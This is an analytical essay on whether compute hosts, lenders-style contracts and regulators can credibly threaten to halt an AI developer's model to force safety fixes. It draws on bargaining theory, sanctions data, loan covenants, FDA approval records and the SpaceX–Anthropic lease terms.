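A developer can also test a halter's resolve in small steps. Schelling compares this to a child who, when told not to go in the water, sits on the bank with bare feet in it, stands up, and then starts wading. A developer could deliver most of a fix, deliver the next one late, and never commit a violation that seems worth a halt. Schelling suggests that a reputation for occasionally being unreasonable can discourage such testing. For a host, that would mean sometimes halting a model over a minor breach, which could frighten away the tenants it wants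 to keep.

### Contracts, graded penalties and fixed rules

Someone who threatens a halt can also commit to it beforehand. *A Theory of Predation Based on Agency Problems in Financial Contracting* (Bolton and Scharfstein, 1990) studies investors who promise to stop funding a firm if it performs poorly. The promise gives the firm's managers a reason to do well, but it also gives competitors a reason to make the firm do badly, since losing its funding may drive it out of the market. The best contract loosens the funding limits to discourage such attacks, though this somewhat weakens the managers' incentives.

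A hosting contract that ended whenever a model failed a safety test would carry the same risk. A rival developer could pay people to search for jailbreaks and report them to the host. Some of that searching would benefit the public, but the rival would choose which model to attack. The host might halt the model with the most determined competitors while a more dangerous one kept running.

A party that doubts it would carry out a full halt can start with a smaller step. In 1992 Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite described this approach to regulation as an enforcement pyramid, in which the regulator begins with persuasion, then moves to warnings and fines, and takes away a company's licence only at the top. Schelling makes a related case for slow pressure. He notes that landlords rarely throw tenants out by force, because turning off the water and electricity works as well and is less likely to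 provoke violence. President Truman used this kind of pressure in June 1945, when French troops were occupying the Aosta Valley in northern Italy against Allied plans. He told de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until the troops withdrew, and they did.

A host could similarly refuse the developer extra capacity, then slow the model down, and disconnect it only if that failed. The host loses little by taking the early steps, so the developer can believe it will take them. But a defect that helps people write malicious software keeps doing damage in the meantime, and the developer can use those weeks to move to another host. The developer may also decide to tolerate the early steps. The host then has to threaten a full halt, and the developer will again ask whether r exceeds h − d.

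Fixed rules take the decision away from anyone who might back down. Schelling compares this to a trip-wire that automatically blows up both sides when an enemy advances. A law might require hosts to disconnect any model that failed a stated test and fine them 2 million dollars a month if they didn't. In the example with r at 25, the fine would reduce the value of carrying on to 24, and the host would prefer to halt. But officials can grant exceptions, and they will feel the most pressure to do so for the models that people depend on most.

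Automatic penalties also suit deterrence better than compellence. A trip-wire can carry an enormous penalty because nothing happens as long as the other side stays where it is. A developer that has to produce a fix may try in good faith and still narrowly fail the test, and an automatic rule would then shut down a model that had become much safer.

### What makes a threat empty

Owning part of the developer weakens a host's threat. If the host owns a tenth of the developer and a halt costs the developer 30 million dollars a month, the host loses 3 million a month through its shares. It will then halt the model only if r is above 29, so the threat that was credible at 28 is no longer credible.

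Users' dependence on the model also makes a threat to halt it harder to believe. Dependence takes time to build, so a threat will often be most believable soon after a release.

Money already spent can have the same result. A firm has a soft budget constraint if it can count on someone else to cover its losses. The economist János Kornai used the term for state enterprises in socialist countries, which paid little attention to profit because the state would rescue them. Dewatripont and Maskin (1995), in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies*, explain how a bank that cares only about profit can also end up rescuing borrowers. In their model, the bank can't tell good projects from poor ones when it first lends. A good project needs 1 unit of money and pays off after one period, while a poor one needs a second unit and a second period.

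Suppose a poor project costs 2 and returns 1.5 when finished. The bank would never knowingly fund it. But once the bank has spent the first unit, it loses 1 by stopping and only 0.5 by continuing, so it pays for the second period. Entrepreneurs with poor projects expect this, so they apply for loans they would not seek if they believed the bank would stop.

A host can get into the same position if it builds a data centre to suit one developer before it knows how carefully that developer works. When a serious defect appears, the host can't recover the construction cost by halting the model, and equipment designed for one tenant may earn little from another, so r is low. Tolerating the defect is therefore cheaper than halting the model. A developer that expects the host to tolerate defects has less reason to prevent them.

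Dewatripont and Maskin find that splitting lending between two banks can restore discipline. The second unit must then come from a new bank, which can't see how well the first bank has supervised the project. The first bank has to share the return with the new one, so it puts less effort into supervision and the project becomes less valuable. If the expected return falls from 1.5 to 0.9, no bank will lend the second unit, and entrepreneurs with poor projects stop applying.

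In their model, the second bank supplies money that the project needs in addition to the first bank's, while a second host can often replace the first. Dividing a developer's business among several hosts is therefore more likely to weaken the threat. They also find that banks that are quick to cut off funding discourage good projects that take a long time to pay off, which may carry over better to hosting. A developer that fears a halt over every visible defect may put off slow safety research because a host can't see the results yet.

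### Assurance

The implied promise to leave a compliant developer alone is harder to make believable when a threat demands action (compellence) than when it forbids action (deterrence). Schelling's example of deterrence, "one more step and I shoot", implies that the speaker won't shoot someone who stops. Each day that the other side stays put and nobody shoots is further evidence for that promise. Someone who demands action has to promise not to make another demand later, which is hard to demonstrate in advance. Schelling notes that blackmailers have this difficulty too.

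Kydd and McManus (2017), in *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining*, find that threats are useful in more situations than assurances. There is usually a range of settlements that two states both prefer to war, and a threat can win one state a better settlement within that range. They find that assurances are necessary only when the states would otherwise go to war, either because they value intermediate outcomes too little or because power is shifting between them.

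Either problem could arise between a halter and a developer. Half a fix might cost the developer a lot and help the host little, leaving no compromise worth having. Power shifts when compliance makes the developer more vulnerable. For example, a developer that hands over a list of every known defect gives the halter material for many more demands, so it may refuse unless it has good reason to think those demands won't follow.

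The halter's formula can also show when a promise is believable. After a complete fix, the defect no longer harms the host, and the host earns h by carrying on, so it will keep a compliant developer only if r is less than h. With h at 30 and d at 4, the host's choices are as follows.

| What the host could earn elsewhere (r) | If the developer refuses | If the developer complies |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | Keeps hosting, because 26 is more than 25 | Keeps hosting |
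| 28 | Halts, because 28 is more than 26 | Keeps hosting, because 30 is more than 28 |
| 32 | Halts | Halts anyway, because 32 is more than 30 |

The developer can believe both the threat and the promise only if r is between 26 and 30. The width of that range equals the harm that the fix spares the host. If d were only 0.5, r would have to fall between 29.5 and 30. A host that suffers little from a defect is therefore unlikely to have an interest in keeping both the threat and the promise. A partial fix also narrows the range. If it removes half the harm, the upper limit falls from 30 to 28.

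A host with better alternatives makes more credible threats but less credible promises. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* argues that power has the same effect for states, making their threats easier to believe and their assurances harder to believe, so a powerful state also needs a reputation for restraint. A host that could earn 32 elsewhere might instead sign a contract that guarantees the developer two more years of capacity once it passes a test. The developer could rely on that promise, but the host would have much less to threaten it with when the next defect appeared.

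### How threats wear out

A developer that loses one host may find another. A rival host gains by taking the developer on if its machines would otherwise earn less than h − d, which is 26 million dollars a month with the same rent and harm as before. When computing power is scarce, few hosts have machines worth so little to them, and the first host can easily find a new tenant, so its threat is credible and would hurt the developer. When capacity is plentiful, the developer can move to another host and the first host can't find a new tenant, so the threat has little effect.

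Hosts also differ in how much of the harm from a model they bear. A developer that leaves a careful host will be accepted most readily by one with little legal liability or little concern for its reputation, and the model will still have the defect when it moves. The move frees the first host from responsibility for the model without making the public any safer.

Developers can also prepare for a threat before it comes. A developer that adapts its software to one host's chips saves money, but the host can then ask for more because moving has become expensive. Economists call this the hold-up problem. A developer that expects it may avoid adapting too closely, or pay for a second host that it doesn't otherwise need. In the earlier example, a halt that was sure to happen would cost the developer 30, so it agreed to a fix costing 20. If a second host cuts that loss to 15, the developer refuses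 because the fix now costs more than the halt.

States have reacted to economic threats in a similar way. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, uses the term "weaponized interdependence" for a situation in which someone can exploit their position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, trace this power to networks in which most traffic passes through a few hubs. One of their main examples is SWIFT, the messaging service banks use to arrange international transfers. A government with authority over such a hub can cut other countries off from the network. It has no comparable power over the oil market, where buyers and sellers have too many ways to trade for there to be a single point of control.

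Using this power gives other countries a reason to escape it. Farrell and Newman report that the US decision to exclude the Chinese company ZTE from global supply chains appears to have led China's government to rethink its reliance on foreign chip makers. When Western governments threatened to cut Russia off from SWIFT in 2014, President Putin said that more and more countries were setting up alternative payment systems. The Western governments had not carried out their threat at that point, so a threat alone can lead countries to look for alternatives.

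Farrell and Newman expect the search for alternatives to take a long time, because a new network is of little use until many others join it. They think it could go faster if American allies took part, since those countries are the most able to build credible alternatives. Developers need money and time to move, but they can do it without persuading everyone else to join them. The largest developers can best afford their own data centres, so a host may first lose its leverage over the companies whose models have the most users.

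Anthropic's new suppliers will leave it less exposed to a halt by any one host, though it is presumably paying them mainly because it needs more computing power. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, a newsletter analysis of the company's stock market filing, puts its longer-term commitments to Google, Amazon, Microsoft and other suppliers at 29.2 billion dollars for 2027 and 44.4 billion for 2028. But SpaceX could give notice to end its lease to Anthropic from January 2027, before the capacity meant to replace it arrives.

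Adding hosts does little to protect a developer from a government that has authority over all of them. A developer with four American hosts still has three if one disconnects it, but loses all four if the US government orders them to disconnect it. The government needs the legal means to give that order. Farrell and Newman note that the European Union could control SWIFT only when its member states agreed unanimously on sanctions, because the EU had no financial regulator with powers like the US Treasury's.

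## Experiments and statistics from outside AI

The bargaining models predict that a party that can only block should get much of what it wants, provided the other side believes the threat and is able to comply. There have been too few threats against AI developers to test this statistically, but other fields have more cases. Psychologists tested the power to block in a laboratory game, and political scientists coded more than a thousand uses of economic sanctions. Economists followed companies that had broken the terms of their loans. Researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviewed twelve years of drug applications.

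### The trucking game

In 1960 the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Robert Krauss published an experiment known as the trucking game. According to *Resource Dilemma Games* (2016), part of an open psychology textbook, pairs of women each ran an imaginary trucking company, called Acme or Bolt. A player earned 60 cents for each trip across the board, minus one cent for every second it took. The quickest route had a one-lane stretch, and if two trucks met there, one had to back up. A player could avoid that stretch by taking a long, winding road, but then lost 10 cents on the trip.

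Some pairs played without gates. In other pairs, only Acme had a gate, which could close the main road to Bolt, and in the rest both players had one. Deutsch and Krauss reported the players' average winnings over 20 trips, shown here in dollars. The last row is what the players would have lost by always taking the long road.

| Condition | Acme | Bolt | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gates | +1.22 | +0.81 | +2.03 |
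| Acme has a gate | −1.19 | −2.87 | −4.06 |
| Both have gates | −4.07 | −4.69 | −8.75 |
| Both always take the long road | −2.00 | −2.00 | −4.00 |

Players without gates soon learned to share the main road. When only Acme had a gate, Acme did better than Bolt but ended up $2.41 worse off than when neither player had one, and Bolt would have lost less by always taking the long road. When both had gates, the stand-offs cost each player more than twice as much as the long road would have.

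Closing the gate was both the threat and the punishment, so the game cannot separate the effect of threatening from the effect of blocking. In *Social Psychological Threat Research*, a review of such experiments, Ramsey (1974) reports that Deutsch and Krauss later gave players more chances to communicate, but the gates cancelled out the benefit. Players did better if the experimenters had coached them to propose fair deals, and talking helped more after a deadlock than before one.

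The gates looked less harmful in other variants of the game. Shomer, Davis and Kelley found in 1966 that many pairs learned to manage the conflict and earned more as the game went on. Kelley's *Experimental studies of threats in interpersonal negotiations* (1965) stressed the importance of whether the person receiving a threat sees it as legitimate. By 1973 Deutsch had also concluded that the harm was avoidable. Players in the early experiments probably saw a closed gate as an unfair claim to the road, but people may accept a threat from someone with higher status or a greater need.

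Ramsey describes two later results that complicate the theory. Bargainers who could both threaten and punish made more threats and were more likely to be believed, yet they reached worse bargains. So a believable threat can still fail if it makes the other side more competitive. People who lost face in front of an audience that mattered to them were more likely to retaliate. Naming a defect publicly makes a private payoff harder, but it may make the developer more determined to refuse.

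The game only loosely resembles a dispute over an AI model. Acme closed the gate to get through first, so it benefited immediately from blocking Bolt, while a host that disconnects a model usually loses rent. The players also had nothing to repair and no standard to meet. They were arguing over who should give way, for stakes of a few dollars. A dispute between a host and a developer is usually closer to the one-gate condition, because the developer can do little to block the host. If a government depends on the model, its dispute with the developer is closer to the two-gate condition, because the developer could withdraw the model.

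### Economic sanctions

A government that imposes economic sanctions can cut off trade or aid, but it cannot write the other country's laws. *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945–2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) describes TIES, a dataset of 1,412 cases in which governments threatened or imposed sanctions to change another country's policies. Nearly half were trade disputes.

The success rate depends heavily on what counts as success. The target gave in, at least partly, in 384 cases, which is 27% of all cases and 37.5% of the 1,024 with a known outcome. Adding negotiated settlements, in which the side making the demand usually gave something up too, raises the total to 576, or 41% of all cases and 56% of those with a known outcome.

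Of those 576 successes, 262 came before any sanctions and 314 afterwards. Governments threatened sanctions without imposing them in 567 cases and imposed them in 845. Threats alone therefore succeeded about 46% of the time, and imposed sanctions about 37%, if every case with an unknown outcome counts as a failure. The threats include many weak ones, because Morgan and colleagues counted even vague threats and treated a threat as over if nobody mentioned it again for a year.

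#### Why successful threats are hard to see

Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, explains how a selection effect makes studies of imposed sanctions underestimate how well threats work. A target that believes a threat and would rather give in than bear the sanctions has good reason to give in before they are imposed. Governments therefore impose sanctions mostly on targets that are stubborn or that doubted the threat.

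Suppose a host threatens to disconnect 100 developers. Sixty make the fix. The host disconnects the other 40, and ten of them then comply. Counting only the disconnections gives a success rate of 25%, although 70 of the 100 developers made the fix.

An earlier, widely used dataset had this problem. It contained 116 uses of sanctions from 1900 to 1990, with a success rate of 34%, but only five ended at the threat stage, and four of those were complete successes. Governments often keep such episodes secret, because the target doesn't want to be seen giving in and the government that made the threat may want to hide that it backed down.

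Drezner therefore turned to disputes in which US officials usually made their threats through a formal procedure, which left a record. The 195 cases concerned trade barriers, labour standards and environmental protection. Drezner counted a concession as significant only if the target changed its behaviour, so passing a law without enforcing it was not enough. Targets made significant concessions in 66.7% of the cases that ended with threats alone and in 41.7% of those in which the United States imposed sanctions. The difference was clear for labour and environmental disputes but fell just short of the usual standards of statistical significance for trade disputes.

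Rearranging the same figures shows how often the United States carried out its threats against countries that had not made a significant concession.

| Subject of the demand | Conceded to the threat | Sanctioned after not conceding | Conceded after sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade barriers | 40 of 86 | 15 of 46 | 5 of 15 |
| Labour standards | 15 of 33 | 7 of 18 | 0 of 7 |
| Environmental protection | 35 of 76 | 38 of 41 | 20 of 38 |
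| All | 90 of 195 | 60 of 105 | 25 of 60 |

The United States carried out its threats in 93% of the environmental cases but only 33% of the trade cases. About 46% of targets conceded at the threat stage in each of the three areas, though more should have conceded to the environmental threats if they had known how likely sanctions were. Many of the countries that resisted the environmental threats changed course within days of being sanctioned, apparently because they had thought the United States was bluffing. The environmental demands may also have been harder to meet, so that it took a more credible threat to get the same response. Either way, a government that always carries out its threats may still have to do so often.

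Governments choose whom to threaten, which further weakens the comparison between threats and sanctions. Drezner notes that they may avoid making threats they expect to fail, which would make threats look more effective than they are. The figures also omit successes in which the target complied before anyone threatened it.

#### What else affected the outcome

The size of the threatened loss matters, as the bargaining formula predicts. *Using the Carrot as the Stick*, an analysis of foreign aid and sanctions, reports that Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues found threats of severe costs far more effective in the TIES data. Bapat and colleagues also warn that earlier studies disagree about what makes sanctions work, partly because their results depend on the statistical model used.

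Among sanctions cases with a known outcome, the target gave in 51% of the time when several governments acted together, compared with 31% when one government acted alone. A target has fewer alternatives when its trading partners act together, as does a developer when all its hosts make the same demand. But governments may also find it easier to join forces over demands that would have succeeded anyway.

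Besides blocking trade, governments can promise aid, recall ambassadors or threaten military force. Morgan and colleagues recorded rewards only where they found evidence of them, and did not look for them in cases without sanctions, so these figures cannot show how many concessions governments won by offering rewards. Military force matters less in Drezner's cases, which makes them a closer match for AI. They also resemble a regulator's demand because the United States wanted a foreign government to change a rule and enforce it, and outsiders could check both. It would be harder to check that a developer had removed a dangerous tendency from a model.

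### Lenders after a broken covenant

Loan contracts usually contain covenants, which are promises about how the borrower will run its business or finances. A company might promise to keep its debt below four times its yearly earnings. Chicago Booth's *Lenders in Charge* explains that if the company breaks the promise, the lender can demand all its money back at once, even if the company has made every payment on time. The lender's power comes from calling in the loan or refusing to lend more. It cannot run the company or, in most cases, appoint its directors.

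Nini, Smith and Sufi (2012), in *Creditor Control Rights, Corporate Governance, and Firm Value*, studied what companies do after breaking a financial covenant. They used the financial reports of all US companies outside the financial sector from 1996 to 2008, and found that 10% to 20% of them reported breaking a covenant in any given year. These companies then bought fewer businesses and invested less in buildings and equipment. They also sharply reduced their debt and their payouts to shareholders, and were more likely to replace their chief executive. An earlier version of the study, Nini, Smith and Sufi (2009), also found more corporate restructurings and more hiring of turnaround specialists.

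A company that breaks a covenant is often already in trouble, so it might have cut its spending without any pressure from lenders. Nini and colleagues found better evidence that lenders played a part: the changes in investment and borrowing coincided with amended loan agreements that restricted the company more tightly. The lender had agreed not to call in the loan, at least for the time being, in return for new promises. Lenders rarely have to carry out the threat, because most broken covenants lead to renegotiation. Counting only the loans that lenders called in would therefore miss most of their influence, just as counting only imposed sanctions misses most of the influence of sanctions.

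The changes of chief executive are harder to trace to lenders because they seldom appear in a contract. Nini and colleagues interpret them as a sign of informal influence. A lender might let the directors know it would be more patient under new management, and the directors would understand what could happen if they ignored the message. But shareholders might also have wanted a new chief executive after a bad year. If lenders did cause some of these changes, they had a say in who ran the company, which goes well beyond accepting or rejecting its plans.

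The companies' operating results and share prices improved after the violations, and Nini and colleagues conclude that the lenders' actions made the average company more valuable. However, some recovery is likely after a bad year, whoever is in charge. Lenders also mainly want their money back, which can lead them to oppose risky investments that would benefit shareholders. The improvement suggests that this conflict was not severe on average, but a host's commercial interests may not match the public's interest in safety as closely.

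A hosting contract could contain something like a loan covenant. The developer might promise that its model will refuse at least 99% of the dangerous requests in an agreed test, and the host could suspend the model if the rate falls below that. Both sides would have accepted the standard before any dispute, so the developer would have less reason to see a threat of suspension as unfair.

Lenders' success is harder to repeat with AI developers for two reasons. First, companies know how to spend and borrow less, and an accountant can confirm that they have done it, whereas a developer may not know how to meet a safety target without making the model worse at something else. Second, a company that breaks a covenant usually has few good alternatives, because the financial problems that led to the violation make it look risky to every other lender. But a model with a serious jailbreak may still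 be popular and profitable, and another host may be glad to run it.

### Drug applications that the FDA refused

A company cannot sell a new drug in the United States until the FDA approves it. Sacks, Shamsuddin and Yasinskaya (2014), in *Scientific and Regulatory Reasons for Delay and Denial of FDA Approval*, examined 302 drugs with a new active ingredient whose makers first applied between October 2000 and September 2012. They left out diagnostic products and applications that companies withdrew before a decision. On the first attempt, the FDA approved 151 of the drugs and turned down the other 151.

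By June 2013, companies had reapplied for 87 of the 151 drugs that the FDA had turned down, and it had approved 71 of them, usually on the second attempt. Half of these approvals came more than 435 days after the first refusal, and the slowest took over six years. The FDA thus approved 82% of the resubmitted drugs, but companies presumably reapplied only when they thought they could satisfy it. The 71 approvals are 47% of all the drugs it had turned down.

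#### What applicants could change

A company can't change a drug's active ingredient without making a different drug, but it can run another trial, propose a different dose, add warnings to the label or improve its manufacturing. Sacks and colleagues found doubts about the dose in 24 of the 151 refusals. In another 20, the trials measured something that the FDA did not accept as a real benefit to patients. Some cancer trials, for example, showed that a drug delayed tumour growth but not that patients lived longer.

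The FDA turned down many of them because the companies' evidence was too weak to show whether the drugs were safe and effective. Such refusals can lead to better knowledge of a product without changing the product. An AI regulator with the same power might get a developer to run more tests, write clearer warnings or limit who can use a model, while leaving the weights unchanged.

Companies could solve some kinds of problems more often than others. The FDA later approved 61.5% of the 39 drugs that had safety problems alone, but only 31.3% of the 48 that had only failed to show enough benefit. A company can sometimes address a safety problem by adding a label that warns doctors not to give the drug to patients with heart disease, but changing the label won't make an ineffective drug work. The FDA approved none of the 11 drugs on which more patients had died than on the comparison treatment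 during the study period. It had the same legal power over all of these drugs, so stronger leverage doesn't explain the difference.

These classifications rest on the judgement of experienced FDA reviewers, because there is no objective measure of why an application fails. Sacks and colleagues also did not test what companies would have done without the FDA. Some would surely have run further trials to persuade doctors or avoid lawsuits.

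#### Influence before any refusal

In *Reputation and Power*, a 2010 history of the FDA, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter describes the agency's control over market entry as gatekeeping power. A company that needs the FDA's approval chooses doses, patients and measures of success that it expects the agency to accept, and may abandon a drug that it expects the agency to turn down. The FDA can therefore influence a trial years before it sees the results, without refusing anything.

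Sacks and colleagues cite estimates that drugs spend an average of eight years between the first clinical tests and approval, and that only one in six drugs that enter clinical trials is ever approved. In their own sample of drugs submitted to the FDA, about three quarters were eventually approved. Together, these figures imply that of every 100 drugs that enter trials, about 23 reach an application and roughly 17 of those are approved. Companies drop the other 77 without applying, so any influence the FDA has over those drugs is missing from its record of refusals. The calculation is rough because the figures come from different groups of drugs. It also doesn't measure the FDA's influence, since companies would abandon many failed drugs anyway.

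This is the selection effect again, at an earlier stage. In Drezner's cases a country gives in after a threat, which can be counted, but a drug company adjusts to a standing rule without anyone having to threaten it. Morgan and colleagues faced the same difficulty with laws that impose sanctions on any country that, for example, supports terrorism. They counted a country only if it broke the law's conditions, because counting every country that complied as a successful threat would have greatly exaggerated how well threats work. Leaving those countries out can understate it, because some may have complied for fear of sanctions.

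Gatekeeping works best when companies can predict the gatekeeper's decision. Half of first applications to the FDA failed, even though companies had spent years and large sums preparing them, so many had evidently misjudged what the agency would accept. Sacks and colleagues recommend that the FDA and companies talk early and often about trial design. This gives the FDA a role beyond approving or rejecting applications. It also inspects factories, reviews the trial data and asks outside experts for advice in difficult cases.

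The drug figures are most relevant to governments that would require approval before an AI model goes on sale, and much less relevant to fixing a model that people already use. Only one of the drugs approved during the study, the painkiller valdecoxib, was later withdrawn for safety reasons, in 2005. When new risks appeared in other drugs, the usual response was to update the label. A drug stays the same after approval, but developers keep changing their models and users keep finding new jailbreaks, so a regulator that approved each AI model only once would soon be dealing with a product it had never tested.

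### Standards, inspection and the cost of refusing

Parties with the power to block seem to do better when they know the standard in advance, can inspect the result and lose little by refusing. The four bodies of evidence roughly fit this pattern.

| Who could block | Standard known in advance | What they could inspect | Cost of blocking to themselves | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player with the only gate | None | Nothing to repair | Time lost on the road | Both players lost money |
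| US government in Drezner's cases | Often, in US law | Foreign laws and their enforcement | Lost trade | 115 of 195 targets made significant concessions |
| Lender | Limits in the loan contract | The company's accounts | A loss if the borrower can't repay | Less investment and debt, more changes of chief executive |
| FDA | Legal tests of safety and effectiveness | Trial data and factories | No lost income, but patients wait | 71 of 151 refused drugs later approved |

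Four cases can't show which of these conditions matters most, because they tend to occur together. Success also means different things in different cases. Sanctions fail if the target country never gives in, but the FDA succeeds when a useless drug never reaches the market. Similarly, whoever halts a model mainly to protect people can succeed even if the developer never fixes it, but not if the goal is a better model.

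A formal procedure for making threats is not enough to make them work. The United States had such a procedure for disputes over labour standards, but none of the seven countries it sanctioned in those disputes made a significant concession. Officials had also carried out their threats in fewer than half of the labour cases in which a country refused, so the remaining countries had some reason to think they could wait.

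Inspection powers are most valuable when the party being inspected has to supply the evidence. The FDA can refuse a drug without proving that it doesn't work, because the company has to show that it does. A host that threatens to disconnect a running model normally has to find the defect first and convince the developer that it is serious. If the contract instead required the developer to show that its model was safe, the host could justify halting the model because test results were missing or unconvincing.

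The FDA's record suggests that it is harder to refuse a drug when patients would lose more from the refusal. The agency approved 68% of first applications for drugs with priority review, which is for treatments that promise a significant improvement for serious conditions, compared with 40% of other first applications. But the priority drugs also offered greater benefits, which could justify accepting greater risks, so the higher approval rate is not a sign that the agency gave way to pressure.

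None of these conditions helps much if the other side can't make the repair. The FDA had clear legal authority, detailed data and little to lose financially, yet fewer than a third of the drugs with only effectiveness problems returned and won approval. Lenders asked for something much easier, because any company can stop buying other companies. A demand that a model refuse a known set of dangerous prompts is closer to what lenders ask for, while a demand that nobody ever find another jailbreak is closer to asking a company to make an ineffective drug work.

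## What cloud contracts and AI laws let their holders demand

Lenders and the FDA act under contracts or laws that set out what they may ask for. The contracts and laws behind a threat to halt an AI model vary more. Some allow a bare halt, meaning the holder can stop a model for any reason. Others allow a halt only after the developer breaks a rule, and sometimes require the holder to lift it once the developer complies. A few laws also let a regulator order the developer to fix the model.

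### SpaceX's lease to Anthropic

When SpaceX leased Colossus 1 to Anthropic in May 2026, Musk made the lease sound conditional on Anthropic's conduct. In posts quoted in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (Willison, 2026), he wrote that he had spent time with senior people at Anthropic and been impressed, and that SpaceX would rent to AI companies "taking the right steps to ensure it is good for humanity". He also wrote that SpaceX could reclaim the machines if a tenant's AI harmed humanity. Willison presumes that Musk alone would decide what counts as harm.

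*Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that it is unclear whether the contract contains this condition. Gene Munster, an investor, told Roytburg that the provision mattered less than "who's running the provision", since Musk can change his mind. Even if the contract repeats Musk's words, they cover only when SpaceX may take the machines back, not what Anthropic could do to keep them. They specify no defect, test or deadline, so Anthropic might become more careful in general but would have no particular repair to make.

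The terms in the two companies' stock market filings are more definite. SpaceX disclosed in May that Anthropic would pay it $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 and that either side could leave on 90 days' notice, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). Neither side needs a reason, so SpaceX could give notice over a jailbreak or to get a higher rent. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* reports that Musk soon wrote that SpaceX had asked for the short term and might need the machines back if computing power became very scarce, though it would give Anthropic a "reasonable off-ramp".

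On 1 June SpaceX told the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" if the agreements ended. As Cape Fear Advisors (2026) explains in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, a company that sells shares to the public must file any contract on which its business substantially depends, and SpaceX was arguing that it didn't depend on this one. It therefore had a reason to make Anthropic sound easy to replace. Because SpaceX chose not to file the contract, outsiders can't check it for Musk's condition.

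The terms had changed by October, when Anthropic disclosed two amended agreements worth up to $120.5 billion. Cape Fear Advisors calculated the exit dates below.

| Terms disclosed | Monthly rent at full capacity | Earliest notice | Earliest exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | $1.25 billion | About August 2026 | Early November 2026 |
| October 2026, first agreement | About $3.1 billion for both agreements | January 2027 | Early April 2027 |
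| October 2026, second agreement | Included above | March 2027 | End of May 2027 |

These dates make the lease poorly suited to emergencies. If SpaceX learned of a dangerous jailbreak in December 2026, it would have to wait until January or March to give notice, and the model could run for another 90 days after that. A separate right to suspend service for a breach would let SpaceX act faster, and Musk's condition would matter most if it gave SpaceX that right. For slower repairs, 90 days might be a reasonable deadline. SpaceX could give notice and offer to withdraw it if Anthropic retrained the model in time. But Anthropic could also use the 90 days to move to other hosts.

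### Whether SpaceX would gain by ending the lease

A host gains by halting a model if the rent it loses is less than what it could earn from another use of the machines, plus the harm it avoids from the model's defect. SpaceX rents out machines and doesn't sell Anthropic's models, so a defect in them probably does it little harm. In that case, its threat to halt a model is credible only if another use of the machines would bring in nearly the full rent.

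In its letter to the SEC, SpaceX cited a shortage of computing power. A shortage would make new tenants easy to find, which suggests that r was high in June. Constantin reports that slow connections to SpaceX's other data centres and mismatched chips had made Colossus 1 a poor site for the company's own training, so the threat depended on finding new tenants.

If other tenants would also pay more, the higher rent in the October terms doesn't weaken the threat, but it does make any gap between tenants more expensive. Suppose Anthropic pays $3.1 billion a month and a defect costs SpaceX $100 million a month in complaints and legal claims. One empty month would cost SpaceX a net $3 billion, which a fix would take 30 months to recover. SpaceX would save little by leaving the machines idle, because it has already paid for the building and the chips. An analyst told Roytburg that electricity was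 the only large running cost.

SpaceX also depends heavily on one tenant, which it doesn't name. That tenant supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter, about $5 billion, up from 19.5% in the second. Bloomberg reported that the tenant was Anthropic, and Cape Fear Advisors finds that the figures are consistent with that. SpaceX would probably need several tenants and some months to replace this one, so a threat to stop service suddenly is less credible.

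News about chip rents in November lowered r further. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, told clients that SpaceX had cut its rent for small clusters of Nvidia's Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour per chip to between $10 and $12, according to the newsletter post *AI* (Parekh, 2026). That was roughly what Anthropic and Google already paid for large clusters. Before the cut, SpaceX could have earned more by dividing a large tenant's machines among small tenants, as long as it could find enough of them. After the cut, it would have earned about the same at best.

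SemiAnalysis also reported that Anthropic would not renew its lease on about 50,000 Nvidia H200s, an older chip. SpaceX offered them to new tenants at about $5 an hour each, below the market rate of $6.53. If every chip ran around the clock, the discount would total about $56 million a month. If Anthropic had been paying the market rate, SpaceX would have gained by replacing it on those chips only if a defect was costing SpaceX more than that.

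Computing power was still expensive. Rents for the B200, a Blackwell chip, fell about 9% in November but remained 48% higher than in late August. Musk says Google, which already pays SpaceX $920 million a month for capacity, wants more. If that is right, r is higher than SpaceX's price cuts suggest, but Musk has an interest in making demand look strong.

Anthropic may also have less to lose from a halt than it did. Its executives told financial analysts in November that its lease with SpaceX would not run past the middle of 2027, according to *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. Musk replied that SpaceX would happily take the machines back, and later wrote that Anthropic had told him it would very probably stay and wanted much more. But Anthropic has a financial reason to leave. According to Cape Fear Advisors, it bought $5.0 billion of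 short-term computing power in the third quarter at a much higher price than it pays under long contracts, and plans to replace it. A tenant that plans to leave in the summer loses only a few months of service if disconnected in the spring, so it would make only cheap repairs to prevent that.

SpaceX's threat was probably strongest in the late summer of 2026, after it gained the right to give notice and before it gave up that right until 2027. Even then, SpaceX had little reason to care whether Anthropic fixed a defect, because d was so small. If another tenant would pay more, SpaceX would want to end the lease whether or not the model was safe.

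### Amazon as host, investor and reseller

Amazon has more ways to put pressure on Anthropic than SpaceX does, and more to lose by using them. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing describes Amazon, Google and Microsoft as its suppliers, competitors, investors and customers all at once. By April 2026 Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic and committed up to $25 billion more, according to inter.capital's *Meet the father of Claude*. In return, Anthropic agreed to spend over $100 billion on AWS over ten years. Amazon also resells Anthropic's models through Bedrock.

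As a reseller, Amazon can remove one model from Bedrock and still rent machines to Anthropic. That would cost Amazon much less than ending the hosting agreement, so Anthropic has more reason to believe Amazon would do it. A defect also harms Amazon more than it harms a company that only rents out machines, like SpaceX, because Bedrock's users are Amazon's own customers and will complain to Amazon when a model misbehaves. The halt would be small, though, because Anthropic could keep selling the same model directly and through other clouds.

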